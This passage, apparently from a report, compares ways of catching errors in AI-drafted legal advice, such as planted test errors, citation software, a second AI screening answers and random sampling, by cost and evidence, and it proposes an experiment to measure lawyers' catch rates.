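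The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If they are too obvious, the service will overestimate how many errors its lawyers catch, and if lawyers learn to recognise fictional tenants, they may check those drafts more carefully than the rest. Planting many errors makes errors more common, which could raise the catch rate, though perhaps with more false alarms, as in Wolfe's experiments. A service would have to keep planting errors to keep this benefit. If it planted them only during an annual test, the result would overstate the catch rate for the rest of the year.

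### Comparing cost, reach and evidence

| Remedy | Cost in reviewers' time | Errors it can reach | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI interview, professional releases the advice | About 60% of a full consultation | Facts the client left out, details that conflict with the transcript | Randomised simulation with actors |
| Reviewer decides first | At least a minute or two per case | Errors and omissions the reviewer would not share | Randomised trial without planted errors |
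| Doubtful advice withheld | Reviewer does the withheld part alone | Wrong advice, but may increase omissions | Randomised survey with near-perfect selection |
| Citation software | Very little, apart from false alarms | Invented or wrong cases, some wrong passages | Legal tests with inserted errors |
| Second AI screens answers | About a tenth of full review in the example above | Mainly errors that reference material can expose | Real patients' questions, judged afterwards |
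| Random sampling | 0.3% of full review for 300 answers in 100,000 | Only those in the sample | Sound mathematics, early use in Utah |
| Risk tiers | A fifth of full review in the example above | Errors in cases sorted correctly | Little direct testing |
| Planted errors | $60 for each one | None directly, but measures any kind planted | Long routine use in airports |

Citation software is the easiest remedy to justify for court papers because it is cheap and researchers have tested it on legal text. A second AI could save far more money on private advice, but the estimate above depends on results from one hospital system with its own approved guidance. The AI interview and the lawyer's short list of issues are the remedies most likely to reduce omissions, but no one has measured how many either one catches.

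A service could obtain the missing figures by planting errors in drafts. It could send 200 of these drafts to lawyers who list the issues before opening each one, and the same 200 to other lawyers who open them immediately. These reviews would cost $24,000, and the results could reliably distinguish a catch rate of 75% from one of 60%.
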